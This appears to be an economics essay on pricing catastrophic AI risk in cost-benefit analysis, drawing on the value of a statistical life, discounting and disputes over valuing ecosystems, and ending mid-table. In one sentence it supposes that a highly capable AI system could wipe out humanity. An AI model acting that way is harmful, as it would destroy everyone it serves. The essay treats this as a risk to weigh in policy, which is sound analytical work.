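# Pricing Catastrophic AI Risk in Cost-Benefit Analysis: Lessons from Disputes over Valuing Ecosystems

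## How governments put a price on a risk of death

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of judging a policy by comparing its gains and losses in money. Governments apply it to roads, flood walls and limits on pollution, and it is usually the core of regulatory appraisal, the official assessment of a proposed rule's costs and benefits. Many such rules change people's chances of dying, so analysts need a way to weigh a slightly lower risk of death against, say, a slightly higher electricity bill. Economists have developed a standard method for this since the 1970s. It suits rules on air filters and road barriers, but it is much less clear that it suits a rule meant to lower the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) kills a large part of humanity, or all of it, because without living people there are no gains or losses to add up. Economists and ecologists have argued for decades over a similar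 difficulty in valuing the natural world, which people also depend on to survive.

### Gains, losses and who could compensate whom

Cost-benefit analysis uses money to represent trade-offs that people would make themselves. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get an improvement or avoid a loss. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for bearing a loss. A household below an ageing dam might pay at most $500 a year to have it strengthened, but refuse anything under $2,000 a year to live with it as it is. Income limits how much the household can pay, but not how much compensation it can require. Which measure an analyst should use depends partly on rights. If the household is entitled to a sound dam, the analyst should use willingness to accept.

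In practice, agencies rely on willingness to pay. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s public guide, *Mortality Risk Valuation*, defines benefits as what individuals would pay for lower risks, and defines costs as the dollar value of the resources used to cut pollution. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's appraisal manual, tells analysts to value effects in pounds where they can and describe the rest in words or physical quantities.

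Hardly any rule benefits everybody. Passing a cost-benefit test only means that the people who gain from a rule could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, which economists call the compensation test. Suppose a limit on a factory's emissions is worth $30 to each of a million neighbours and costs the firm and its customers $20 million. The neighbours gain $30 million in total, so they could pay the losers $20 million and still be better off. They don't have to make this payment, and in practice such payments are usually not made. EPA accepts that the test leaves out how gains and losses are distributed, and considers it alongside ethical concerns, enforceability and the law. The test also assumes that the losers will be alive to receive compensation, which would not be true after extinction.

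### The value of a statistical life

For a risk of death the calculation runs as follows. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $10,000 to be rid of it. Without the hazard, the group can expect one death fewer, since 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1. Together its members would pay 1,000 × $10,000, or $10 million, for that one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life: what a group would together pay for small risk reductions that prevent one expected death. The same figure comes from dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk:

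value of a statistical life = $10,000 ÷ 0.001 = $10 million

EPA reaches an identical total with 100,000 people who each pay $100 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000.

Each of the 1,000 people has answered a question about a small change in the odds, without knowing who would have died, and none has put a price on being killed. Resources' *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* points out that people sometimes take the "value of a statistical life" for the value of a named individual's life. EPA once proposed to replace the term with "value of mortality risk reduction", and to report the figure per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In those units $10 million becomes $10 per person, which sounds less like the price of a life but has the same effect on an appraisal.

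The evidence behind the official American number is old, and the estimates vary widely. EPA (2024), in its guidelines for economic analysis, recommends a central value of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, based on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991. These range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. Five come from surveys, and the other 21 come from studies of the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If workers in one trade face an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and earn $1,000 more for it, the implied value is $10 million. EPA concedes that the wage studies may contain considerable measurement error and that people's attitudes to risk and income may have changed since.

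Even so, the number lets analysts compare a rule's benefits with the cost of compliance. A rule that cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for 50 million people would prevent about 500 expected deaths a year, worth $5.35 billion at EPA's central value. American practice has partly moved away from this approach. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency was dropping monetary estimates of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits.

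The value of a statistical life holds only over a limited range of risks. EPA rules typically lower the annual risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000. Applying the same value to much larger risks soon gives strange answers. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, interviewed in Gilson (2026), observes that a $10 million value implies paying $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about $86,000. Avoiding a 10% chance would take $1 million, which most people could not raise. The value measures how steeply willingness to pay rises when the risk is close to zero, and the studies behind it give no reason to expect willingness to pay to keep rising at the same rate all the way to certain death.

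The formula also gives the same value whether people die separately or together. If the 1,000 people work in separate places and face separate risks of 1 in 1,000, then in a typical year none, one or two of them die. If they all work in one building that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of collapsing and killing everyone inside, the expected number of deaths is still one, each person's risk is unchanged, and the formula still gives $10 million. Many people would still see the two situations as quite different. EPA lists "ordinary/catastrophic" among eight features of a risk that affect how people perceive it, and warns that applying a value from one kind of risk to another may introduce bias. It also finds too little evidence to support a numerical correction for most of these features, so the default value stays the same for both situations.

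### Discounting the future

Costs of a rule tend to come early and benefits late. Discounting puts them on one scale by giving a later benefit less weight; the Reuters reporter Parashuraman explains it as treating £100 today as worth more than the promise of £100 in future. A benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of

B ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the yearly discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) built the British rate from several parts. Half a percentage point stood for plain impatience. Two points stood for the expectation that people will be richer later, so that an extra pound will matter less to them. One more point was an allowance for catastrophic risk, meaning upheavals that an appraisal would not normally include. The total was 3.5%, and the government has since cut it to 3%, a change that the University of York (2026) described as the first significant revision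 in a quarter of a century. On £100 million due in thirty years, the cut raises the present value from about £36 million to £41 million.

Small differences in the discount rate have enormous effects over centuries. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, gives an example: at 5% a year, the life of Christopher Columbus would count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people now living, which few people believe. A partial remedy is to discount lives at a lower rate than money. HM Treasury's guidance of February 2026 set a rate of only 1.5% for effects on health and life, because an additional year of life does not lose its worth as incomes rise.

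If the allowance for catastrophe is read literally as a 1% chance each year that some disaster wipes out a project's benefits, it implies a chance of about 63% over a century. It also takes the danger as given and counts later benefits somewhat less because of it, whereas a rule on catastrophic AI risk is meant to change that danger. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the study behind the British cut, found that the old allowance mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence without specifying how much of each. They kept the 1% figure but justified it differently. Most public projects bring the largest benefits when the country is doing well, which makes those benefits worth less as protection. For projects that bring their benefits in a disaster, such as preparations for a pandemic, they recommended a total rate of 1.5%, at which the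 £100 million above would be worth £64 million today. They thought that even with a better rate, irreversible losses such as extinction call for methods that value keeping a choice open.

### Catastrophic AI risk and preconditions

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes deaths or damage on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. Jones describes two ways AI could cause extinction. Someone could use it to make a weapon such as an engineered virus, or a system far more capable than people could wipe them out itself, perhaps without malice. The concern is no longer fringe. Leigh devoted his May 2026 lecture to it and cited a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2025, of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. The median respondent put the probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or 10%, depending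 on the question's wording.

These are opinions about an event that has never happened. Spread evenly over fifty years, a 5% chance comes to roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, which is at the top of the range in which EPA applies the value of a statistical life, although the 5% total looks far outside it. The size of each person's yearly risk may therefore be a smaller problem than the fact that everyone would live or die together, as in the building that collapses, but with nobody outside.

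A precondition is something without which nothing else a person values could exist or be enjoyed, and human survival is the plainest case. Leigh's lecture puts the point in the standard notation of welfare economics:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here W is society's welfare, E is the average over possible futures, c_t is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing people get from it, and ρ is the discount rate. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession lowers c_t for some years. Extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, and because S_t multiplies everything else, no amount of consumption can make up for it.

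Many catastrophic AI risks involve less than total loss. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid that killed 10,000 people would be a national disaster, but the survivors would still have incomes, preferences and a future, and an appraisal could count the deaths in the ordinary way. The doubts about cost-benefit analysis grow as the possible outcome comes closer to removing one of these preconditions.

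### What ecosystems can and cannot teach

Ecosystem services are the benefits people get from nature, such as pollination, clean water and flood protection. One wetland among many is easier to price than all the world's ecosystems together, since *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that human life would be impossible without at least some of them. In much the same way, a small cut in AI risk is easier to price than human survival. The dispute over ecosystems is also older, so economists have already run surveys, statisticians have drawn up accounts for nature, governments have used the results in appraisals, and critics have had time to find the mistakes. The essay is sceptical, and warns that valuations later found to be overstated may discredit conservation more widely. Advocates of AI safety who use a very large number take the same risk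 with their own cause.

Ecosystem losses are often gradual and local, which makes them easier to observe than an AI catastrophe. By some estimates, a strip of trees and natural vegetation 40 feet wide on each side of a stream can keep out 75% or more of the pollutants, and researchers can check this by sampling the water. When a similar strip disappears elsewhere, they can compare the water before and after. An AI catastrophe has no such precedent. Insurers know that about 1 house in 300 catches fire each year, Leigh notes, while estimates for extinction have to come from models, sparse evidence and expert judgement.

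The contrast is weaker than it first looks, because what can be measured often has not been. One survey covered nearly 400 studies on water and ecosystem services, and most of them established no link between environmental conditions and human welfare. Ecologists also have no earlier collapse of a human-inhabited biosphere to study, and some fear that one would come too suddenly for anyone to correct. Disputes about single wetlands are therefore a poor guide to AI catastrophe compared with disputes about the biosphere.

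A harder difference to overcome is what people would give up for safety. Preserving a marsh means giving up farmland or building plots, and an analyst can look up what those sell for. With AI, the danger and the hoped-for benefits come from the same technology. Leigh compares it to a bridge that halves the travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing under everyone on it. A rule that slows AI down may also delay medical treatments, so its costs as well as its benefits may include lives. In the disputes over ecosystems, the hard part was nearly always valuing what conservation would save. With an AI rule, the costs may be hard to value too.

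Whether cost-benefit analysis still works for a precondition is too broad a question to test, but it contains three narrower ones. The first is whether a price can be defined. This requires a sum of money that people would pay, or accept, in exchange for the change in question, and it is not obvious that any sum would be enough for the loss of everything money can buy. The second is whether the expected loss is finite. Analysts multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results, and if the losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the total has no limit. The third is whether the resulting number helps a government decide, which it may not do even if a price can be defined and the expected loss is finite. Jones's estimates of how much to spend on reducing AI risk, for instance, range from nothing to more than 20% of US output, depending on what he assumes about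 the danger and about how well the spending would work.

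## Pricing a whole against pricing a small change

Analysts can price a small cut in the risk of death because people regularly trade money against small risks. Nobody trades all of human survival for money, so analysts have to price it another way, such as by multiplying up the price of a small part. A team of ecologists and economists led by Robert Costanza did this for the natural world in the 1990s, and their critics worked out where the multiplication goes wrong.

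### A price for the biosphere

*The Value of the World's Ecosystem Services and Natural Capital* (Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues, 1997) estimated that ecosystems supplied services worth about $33 trillion a year, within a range of $16 trillion to $54 trillion. It compared this with a world output of $18 trillion, which was the figure for 1987. *The value of ecosystem services* (Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues, 1998) acknowledged that the correct figure for 1994, the year of the prices used, was about $25 trillion. The $33 trillion estimate is higher than either output figure.

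The method was simple. The team divided the Earth's surface into 16 types of ecosystem and listed 17 services, from pollination to water supply. At a one-week workshop in California they gathered estimates from more than 100 earlier studies, most of which valued a particular service in a particular place. They converted each estimate into 1994 dollars per hectare per year, took averages, and added up the services to get a value for one hectare of each type. Then they multiplied by the area of that type worldwide. With the areas and unit values that Costanza and colleagues published in 1998, five of the types work out like this:

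| Ecosystem | Area (million hectares) | Value per hectare per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | 33,200 | $252 | $8.4 trillion |
| Estuaries | 180 | $22,832 | $4.1 trillion |
| Tropical forest | 1,900 | $2,007 | $3.8 trillion |
| Swamps and floodplains | 165 | $19,580 | $3.2 trillion |
| Grassland and rangeland | 3,898 | $232 | $0.9 trillion |

About half of the $33 trillion came from one service, nutrient cycling (the movement of nitrogen, phosphorus and other elements through soil, water and living things). Deserts, tundra and ice added nothing to the total, because the team found no studies that valued them.

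Costanza, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services*, repeated the exercise with newer studies and got $125 trillion for 2011, up from the original $46 trillion in the same dollars. World output that year was about $75 trillion. The team attributed most of the increase to more complete studies, which raised the values per hectare. The value of a hectare of coral reef rose from about $8,000 a year to about $352,000, largely because researchers had begun to count protection against storms and erosion. Over the same period, the recorded area of reef fell from 62 million to 28 million hectares. The lost reef is worth $0.3 trillion a year at the old value per hectare and $11.9 trillion, about forty times as much, at the new one.

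### Why the pieces do not add up

Multiplying by area gives every hectare the same value as the ones studied. Economists object that the value of an extra unit depends on how many units there already are. They call the value of such a small change marginal value, as distinct from the value of the whole. A blueberry bee may pollinate $20 worth of fruit in her lifetime, in an example from Issues in Science and Technology, but losing her costs the farmer almost nothing if other bees would have visited the same flowers.

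The size of the error is easy to calculate for the strips of vegetation that keep pollutants out of streams. Suppose each 40-foot strip removes three quarters of the pollution that reaches it. The first strip removes 75% of the original load, the next about 19%, and the fifth only 0.3%. If the first strip is worth $1,000 and value follows the amount removed, all five together are worth about $1,330. Multiplying the first strip's value by five gives $5,000, almost four times that total, while multiplying the fifth strip's value of about $4 by five gives only $20. An average from published studies could be too high or too low, depending on whether researchers happened to study places where the service was scarce or plentiful.

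Location causes a similar problem. A wetland upstream of a city prevents more flood damage than one with nobody living downstream. Researchers found that the value of inland wetlands, the best-studied type in the 2014 update, varied with the size of the site, the country's income and population, and the presence of other wetlands nearby. Together, the 16 variables in their statistical model explained less than half of the variation in value.

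The difficulty is greatest when almost nothing is left. In 1997, Costanza and colleagues drew a demand curve for essential services that rises without limit as the quantity falls towards the minimum that people need, and wrote that the total value of ecosystems is in one sense infinite. Their calculation assumed no sharp thresholds, although they thought thresholds almost certainly exist. Toman (1998), in *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services*, called their $33 trillion total "a serious underestimate of infinity", a phrase other economists have repeated. His criticism applies to the method too, because the total is much too low as a measure of what people would lose without any ecosystems and doesn't help to value one more hectare of marsh.

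Sagoff (2008), in *On the Economic Value of Ecosystem Services*, argued that services such as the climate system are too "lumpy" to price in increments. He also pointed out that a low price does not imply a small benefit. Each breath of air keeps a person alive, but its market price is zero because air is plentiful.

### Can the total exceed everyone's income?

A value based on willingness to pay cannot exceed what people have to spend, so a world that earns $25 trillion a year cannot pay $33 trillion a year for anything. The economist Nancy Bockstael and colleagues raised this objection in 2000.

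Costanza and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in 1998. They imagined two planets, identical except that people pay full price for every service of nature on one and nothing on the other. Measured output includes those services on the first planet. Our world is closer to the second, where output leaves most of them out, so their value can exceed measured output. The team defended scaling up from small changes by saying that statisticians also multiply prices by quantities to calculate national output. Farming would also have an infinite value if we priced the loss of all of it, yet nobody objects to a figure for farming's share of the economy.

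The point about income is correct. If forest owners charged for clean air, recorded incomes would rise along with recorded spending, so an accounting total at imagined prices can exceed today's output without contradiction. But a total defended this way does not measure what anyone would pay to keep the biosphere or accept as compensation for losing it. The comparison with farming has the same limit. Farming's share of output is useful for comparing it with mining or banking, but not for deciding how much to spend on preventing every farm on Earth from failing.

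The method also differed somewhat from the one used to calculate national output. Where they could, Costanza and colleagues included consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond the price they pay. National output excludes this, so their total mixed two kinds of value. In the 2014 update, Costanza and colleagues conceded that global totals are not designed for any particular decision and serve mainly to raise awareness. For anything beyond marginal changes, they recommended models of the whole system in which values change as ecosystems do. The 1997 figure attracted attention, but its usefulness for appraisal comes from the local studies on which it was based.

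### From hectares to lives

The value of a statistical life is also a unit value derived from small changes. Applying a value of $10 million per statistical life to a 50% risk of death gives $5 million per person, which is more than most people will ever own.

A small model shows how payments behave when the risk is large. Suppose a person has $1 million, counting future earnings, and money is worthless to them once they are dead. Let death count as 0 and let the wellbeing of being alive with wealth w be

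u(w) = 1 − 90,909 ÷ w

so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The constant, $90,909, makes the value of a statistical life exactly $10 million for very small risks. If the person faces a risk of death p, the most they would pay to remove it, P, satisfies

u(1,000,000 − P) = (1 − p) · u(1,000,000)

The left side is a safe but poorer life, and the right side is a richer life with a chance of losing it. If instead the person is safe and somebody wants to impose the risk, the least they would accept, A, satisfies

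(1 − p) · u(1,000,000 + A) = u(1,000,000)

Solving these gives P = $1 million × 10p ÷ (1 + 10p) and A = $1 million × 10p ÷ (1 − 11p), with the following results:

| Risk of death | $10 million × risk | Most the person would pay | Least the person would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $999 | $1,001 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $91,000 | $112,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $333,000 | $1.1 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $833,000 | no sum is enough |
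| 100% | $10 million | $909,000 | no sum is enough |

For a tiny risk the three amounts are practically equal, so an analyst appraising an air filter can usually ignore the difference, although surveys find larger gaps between willingness to pay and willingness to accept than this model predicts. As the risk grows, willingness to pay levels off just below the person's wealth. Willingness to accept has no such limit, and once the risk reaches 1 in 11, no payment is enough. That cut-off depends on the formula for wellbeing, and would be higher for someone who gained more wellbeing from great wealth. But no payment would be enough for someone to accept certain death if they care only about what they can spend while alive.

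Compensation rises so fast because the higher the risk, the less likely a person is to live to spend the money, as the philosopher John Broome explained in *How to value a person's life* (2022). In standard decision theory, a 50% risk of death is exactly 5,000 times as bad as a 0.01% risk. The payments don't keep to that ratio because the value of money to the person changes with the risk, so they aren't a consistent measure of how bad each risk is.

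### Compensation for a certain death

Broome (1978) had seen much earlier that this was a problem for cost-benefit analysis as a whole. *Trying to value a life* applied the compensation test to projects that kill people, considering immediate deaths and leaving out bequests. Money is no use to the dead, so no finite sum compensates a person for dying, and every project that kills anyone fails the test. That cannot be a reason to reject them all, because a project might spare millions of people great suffering and still kill someone.

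Economists had found a way around this, which Broome traced to E. J. Mishan. They value the risk in advance, as they do when calculating the value of a statistical life. Suppose a new tunnel exposes 10,000 people to an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each, and each accepts $1,000 for it. The cost is then $10 million, which the benefits of a useful tunnel can cover. On average, one of the 10,000 dies, and that person would have refused any sum had they known they would die.

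Broome thought the method took advantage of people's ignorance. He imagined a computer that has already put the names of a project's victims in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, everyone accepts a modest payment and the project goes ahead. If somebody opened it, the people named would refuse and the project would fail. In another of his cases, a government has to choose between a project that will kill one known person and one that will kill a thousand people nobody can yet identify. The method favours killing the thousand. If people ignore any chance below 1 in 10 million, a country of 50 million could kill five of its people at random and record no cost.

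Defenders of the method reply that governments have to decide in advance, when nobody knows more than the risks. People run small risks for good reasons, and driving across town for dinner is not a mistake just because a crash is possible. Economists often limit their claims accordingly. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, for instance, does not address what a government should spend to rescue an identified coal miner trapped in a cave-in. Broome was not persuaded, because the government knows that somebody will die even if it does not know who. His objection is strongest when officials know more than the public or could easily find out, as with the sealed box. When nobody can know who will die, and the same people benefit from many such projects over a lifetime, valuing the risk in advance at least respects choices they would make themselves.

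He did not conclude that life has infinite value. He observed that perhaps no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, yet nobody would infer that a fine day is infinitely valuable. Money is too weak a measure for death, just as roses are too weak a measure for large losses. A project is good if it passes the compensation test and the compensation is actually paid, but one that fails the test may still be worth doing, because failure only means that nobody can fully compensate every loser.

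In the 2022 lecture, Broome added older objections to adding up everyone's compensation payments. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the sums can rank situation A above B and also B above A. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome criticises the EPA for relying on the compensation test as recently as 2023, when it revised its estimate of the damage from carbon emissions.

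### When no winners remain

Part of Broome's complaint does not apply to a risk of extinction. Extinction would kill everyone, so the identity of the victims is not hidden, and nobody knows in advance that even one person will die. If the chance were one in a million, each living person could name a price for accepting the risk, receive the money and very probably live to spend it. So the standard defence answers objections about what people know in advance better here than it does for the tunnel.

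It works less well for compensation. After a fatal accident in the tunnel, 9,999 of the people at risk are still alive, and travellers are still saving time and could pay more in tolls to support the victim's family. After extinction, nobody has gained and nobody is left to pay or receive compensation. Any compensation therefore has to be paid while the catastrophe is still only a possibility.

Payment in advance also soon reaches a limit, because no outsiders exist to provide the money. The person in the model wants $112,000 to bear a 1% risk, and paying every American that much would take more than a year of the country's output. The money could only come from extra wealth that AI creates. A project with a 1% risk of extinction would pass if it made everyone at least $112,000 better off, which is demanding but perhaps not impossible. At a 5% risk, the lower of the two median answers in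 the survey of AI researchers, everyone would need to gain at least $1.1 million. At 10%, the higher median, no gain would be enough under the model's assumptions.

Even then, the payments cover only people who are alive to accept them. Later generations cannot agree to a price, and if the project goes badly they will never exist. Broome also sets aside any value that the human species may have beyond the wellbeing of its members, and acknowledges that his approach may therefore miss part of what is bad about extinction.

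### Which AI questions concern small changes

In 1997 Costanza and colleagues themselves said that it makes sense to value small changes on a large scale, such as a slight shift in the composition of the whole atmosphere, and large changes on a small scale, such as the loss of a local forest. Many questions about AI concern one of these kinds of change.

A rule that slightly lowers the risk of a catastrophe makes a small change, even though the catastrophe itself would be large. Suppose security requirements for AI developers lower the yearly chance of extinction from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. That cuts each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which is well inside the range where the value of a statistical life applies. At $10 million per statistical life, the cut is worth $1,000 per person, or $100 billion a year in a country of 100 million people. This figure leaves out later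 generations and any extra weight for everyone dying together, and someone still has to show that the rule has this effect. But if the figure already exceeds the cost of the rule, counting the missing items would only strengthen the case for it. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid that kills 10,000 people is a large change, though on a much smaller scale than extinction.

Whether to build a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone is a different kind of question, because the possible change is large and would affect everyone. The person in the model would pay at most $500,000 to prevent the project but would not accept any sum to allow it. An analyst who uses willingness to pay may therefore approve a project that willingness to accept would rule out. As with the household below the dam, the choice between the two measures depends on whether the public or the developer holds the right,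 and cost-benefit analysis cannot settle that.

A government can also face the same decision in small pieces. Suppose it approves 100 AI projects one at a time, each adding a 0.1% chance of extinction. The usual formula prices each project's risk at $10,000 per person, so every project passes if it brings benefits of $11,000 per person. Together, the projects carry about a 9.5% chance of extinction, which the person in the model would not accept for any amount of money. Wetlands can disappear in the same way if each building plot is priced as though the rest of the marsh will remain. Appraisers can avoid this only by pricing each project's risk on top of the risks already accepted, so that the hundredth project costs far more than the first.

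## Substitutability: when more of one thing can replace another

As builders drain a marsh plot by plot, each remaining plot becomes more valuable, by an amount that depends on how well something else could replace what the marsh provides. If the city downstream can clean its water with filters for $1 per cubic metre, the marsh's water cleaning is never worth more than that. Without filters or any other source of clean water, the value of the last plots has no such limit. Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one good makes up for less of another.

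### Can machines replace nature?

Economists began to argue about this in the 1970s, when many people feared that the world would run out of oil and minerals. Robert Solow showed in 1974 that living standards need not fall as resources run out if machines can replace them easily enough. He also wrote that collapse is unavoidable if there is a limit to how much output each unit of resources can yield. John Hartwick added a practical rule in 1977. A country that earns $10 billion from its oil, after paying for extraction, should invest all $10 billion in machines and buildings so that its consumption can stay level. Economists now call this view weak sustainability. It allows a generation to use up nature as long as the total value of the machines, knowledge and nature it passes on does not fall.

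Supporters of strong sustainability reply that nature and machines usually work together. Herman Daly pointed out that a sawmill is useless without a forest, and a fishing boat without fish. Paul Ekins and colleagues used the term critical natural capital for the parts of nature that provide essential services and have no replacement. On this view, a country has to keep those parts intact, whatever else it builds. Costanza argued in *Social Goals and the Valuation of Natural Capital* (2003) that a shortage of human-made capital used to hold the economy back, and a shortage of nature now does.

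It is hard to know in advance which parts of an ecosystem are critical. The passenger pigeon was once the most abundant bird in the world, and nobody predicted its extinction. Farley (2012), in *Ecosystem services*, describes a theory that links this extinction to Lyme disease about a hundred years later. Without the pigeons to eat the acorns, the theory goes, mice and deer multiplied, and so did the ticks that spread the disease. Whether something can be replaced also depends on who needs it and how much of it is gone. When a local water source fails, a rich town can buy filters or bring in water, but a poor town may be unable to do either.

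Eric Neumayer, who wrote a book comparing the two positions, concluded that evidence cannot settle which is right, because the answer depends on technologies that nobody has invented yet. In a review of the economics of biodiversity that the British Treasury published in 2021, Partha Dasgupta treated nature as an asset and its services as the income from it, and argued that the asset's price should reflect how easily anything else could replace it. That approach is compatible with either position, but his reading of the ecology was closer to strong sustainability. The processes that regulate the climate, form soil and break down waste depend on one another, so enough damage to one can make the others fail, and machines can replace few of them on a large scale. By his figures, machines, buildings and roads per person doubled between 1992 and 2014, while natural capital per person fell by nearly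 40%. Whether the world became richer on balance depends on the price of nature, and therefore on the elasticity of substitution.

### What the elasticity does to wellbeing and prices

Most research on this uses the same formula. Let C be the goods people buy, E the services they get from nature, and s the elasticity of substitution. Wellbeing U is then

U = [a · C^((s−1)/s) + (1−a) · E^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

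where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on bought goods. It is easiest to see what s does with equal weights (a = 0.5) and a starting point where C, E and U are all 1.

If s is 2, the formula becomes U = (0.5√C + 0.5√E)². When nature disappears completely, wellbeing falls to 0.25. Quadrupling consumption brings it back to 1, so extra consumption can fully compensate people for losing all of nature.

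If s is 0.5, the formula becomes

U = 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/E)

As E shrinks towards zero, 0.5/E grows without limit and wellbeing falls to zero, however large C is. Compensation becomes impossible long before then, because U cannot exceed 2E even with infinite consumption. Once people have lost more than half of nature, no amount of bought goods can restore their original wellbeing. Every value of s below 1 produces such a ceiling. When s is exactly 1, wellbeing still falls to zero if nature vanishes, but enough consumption can make up for any partial loss.

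The same formula gives a price for nature, which is the amount of consumption a person would give up for one more unit of E:

price of nature = ((1−a)/a) · (C/E)^(1/s)

The price rises as nature becomes scarcer relative to bought goods, and it rises faster when s is low:

growth of nature's price = (growth of C − growth of E) ÷ s

Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, nature shrinks by 0.5% a year and the elasticity of substitution between them, s, is 0.5. The price of nature's services then grows by 2.5% ÷ 0.5, or 5% a year, and a service worth $1,000 today is worth about $11,500 in fifty years. If s is 2, the price grows by 1.25% a year and the same service is worth only about $1,900. Using today's price for all fifty years means assuming that bought goods are a perfect substitute for nature.

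Freeman and Groom warn against projecting such growth forward indefinitely. If nature makes up 10% of the value of everything people enjoy today, the 5% rule raises its share to more than half within a century. That increase may be right for something essential that is running out, but an analyst should be aware of it before adopting the rule.

### What the surveys find

Researchers can't observe s directly, so they estimate it from how willingness to pay varies with income. If people with 10% more income would pay 6% more for the same marsh, the income elasticity of willingness to pay is 0.6. Under the formula above, s is 1 divided by that number, or about 1.7.

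This is close to the best available estimate. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, collected 735 pairs of average incomes and average payments from 396 surveys in 74 countries. They found an income elasticity of 0.59, which implies an s of 1.70 (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 2.22). They also estimated that between 1993 and 2016 output per person grew by 1.82% a year while ecosystem services shrank by 1.01% a year. Together these figures imply that the price of nature should rise by about 1.7% a year. Freeman and Groom report a preliminary result of about 1.3 from a laboratory experiment designed to measure the elasticity differently.

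The surveys cannot settle the argument in favour of weak sustainability. An elasticity of 1.7 would do so if taken literally, since it implies that people could be fully compensated for losing all of nature, but most of the surveys asked about small local improvements. Where a survey described several sizes of improvement, Drupp and colleagues used the smallest. The estimates also vary a good deal. In the quarter of the sample with the highest incomes, the income elasticity was 1.9, which would put s at about 0.5, although the margin of error was wide.

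A minimum requirement changes the picture even if the surveys are right about today. If people need some quantity M of nature to survive, the price rule becomes

growth of nature's price = (1/s) × [growth of C − growth of E × E/(E − M)]

If consumption grows by 2% a year, nature declines by 0.5% a year and the income elasticity is 0.6, the price grows by 1.5% a year when nature is far above the minimum. It grows by 4.5% a year when nature is only 10% above the minimum, and by about 32% a year at 1% above. A survey of people who live comfortably above the minimum could not detect this acceleration, which is why Freeman and Groom caution against using today's estimates for the distant future.

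### Rising prices in official appraisals

Most official guidance still keeps the value of an ecosystem service constant over time. *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues, 2024) proposed that it should rise in proportion to real income, an elasticity of 1. This was a compromise between the surveys, which imply elasticities of roughly 1.3 to 2.5, and expert judgements as low as 0.5. If incomes grow by 2% a year and the discount rate is 2%, the two rates cancel, so a service worth $100 a year for a century has a present value of about $10,000 instead of $4,300, an increase of 131%. If the service also declines as fast as threatened species have, the increase is more than 180%.

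Some governments have taken limited steps to raise the value of ecosystem services over time. The Netherlands raises the value of scarce services by 1% a year, so a service valued at $1,000 today would be valued at about $1,600 in fifty years. A Dutch working group kept that rate in 2025, although experts told it the rate was much too low. German guidelines link the values to income. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Environmental discount rate review conclusion* (2021) rejected a special discount rate for the environment and preferred to raise the values themselves, and Freeman and Groom recommended in 2026 that they rise with income per person unless better evidence is available.

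These adjustments work only where some substitution is possible. Freeman and Groom argue that monetary appraisal reaches its limit when nothing can substitute for what is lost. No finite price is valid in that case, they say, so a government should set physical limits instead, as safe minimum standards do. Other losses can be made up for, but only by certain kinds of gain. *Bringing the economics of biodiversity into policy and decision-making* (2026) suggests that a developer who destroys woodland might have to create other woodland, and that one who harms a species at risk might have to help that same species. It also suggests that gains for a different species could make up for harm to an abundant one.

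### Would losing agriculture cost only 3% of output?

In 2007 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that agriculture and forestry produce less than 3% of total output, and that climate change has little effect on the rest. He argued that even if farm productivity fell by a third over half a century, people would have to wait only until 2051 for the income they would otherwise have had in 2050. Farley quotes this as an example of weak sustainability taken to the point where even food has a substitute. Schelling's arithmetic is reasonable for the one-third decline he described, but critics often treat his argument as a claim that the world could lose all its farms and only 3% of its output.

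Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that in an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to the industry's sales divided by GDP. If farm sales equal 3% of GDP, a 1% fall in farm productivity lowers output by 0.03%. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) explains that these sales-to-GDP ratios add up to more than 1 because firms also sell to one another. Nothing else about the industry matters for a small change, so the same percentage change in productivity has the same effect on output whether it happens at an electricity company or at a chain of clothes shops with equal sales.

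For a large change, the elasticity also matters. The table applies the wellbeing formula to food and everything else, with food at 3% of spending. The last three columns show overall losses, so 21% means people are as badly off as if they had lost 21% of everything.

| Food lost | 3% share × loss | s = 2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Half | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 27% |
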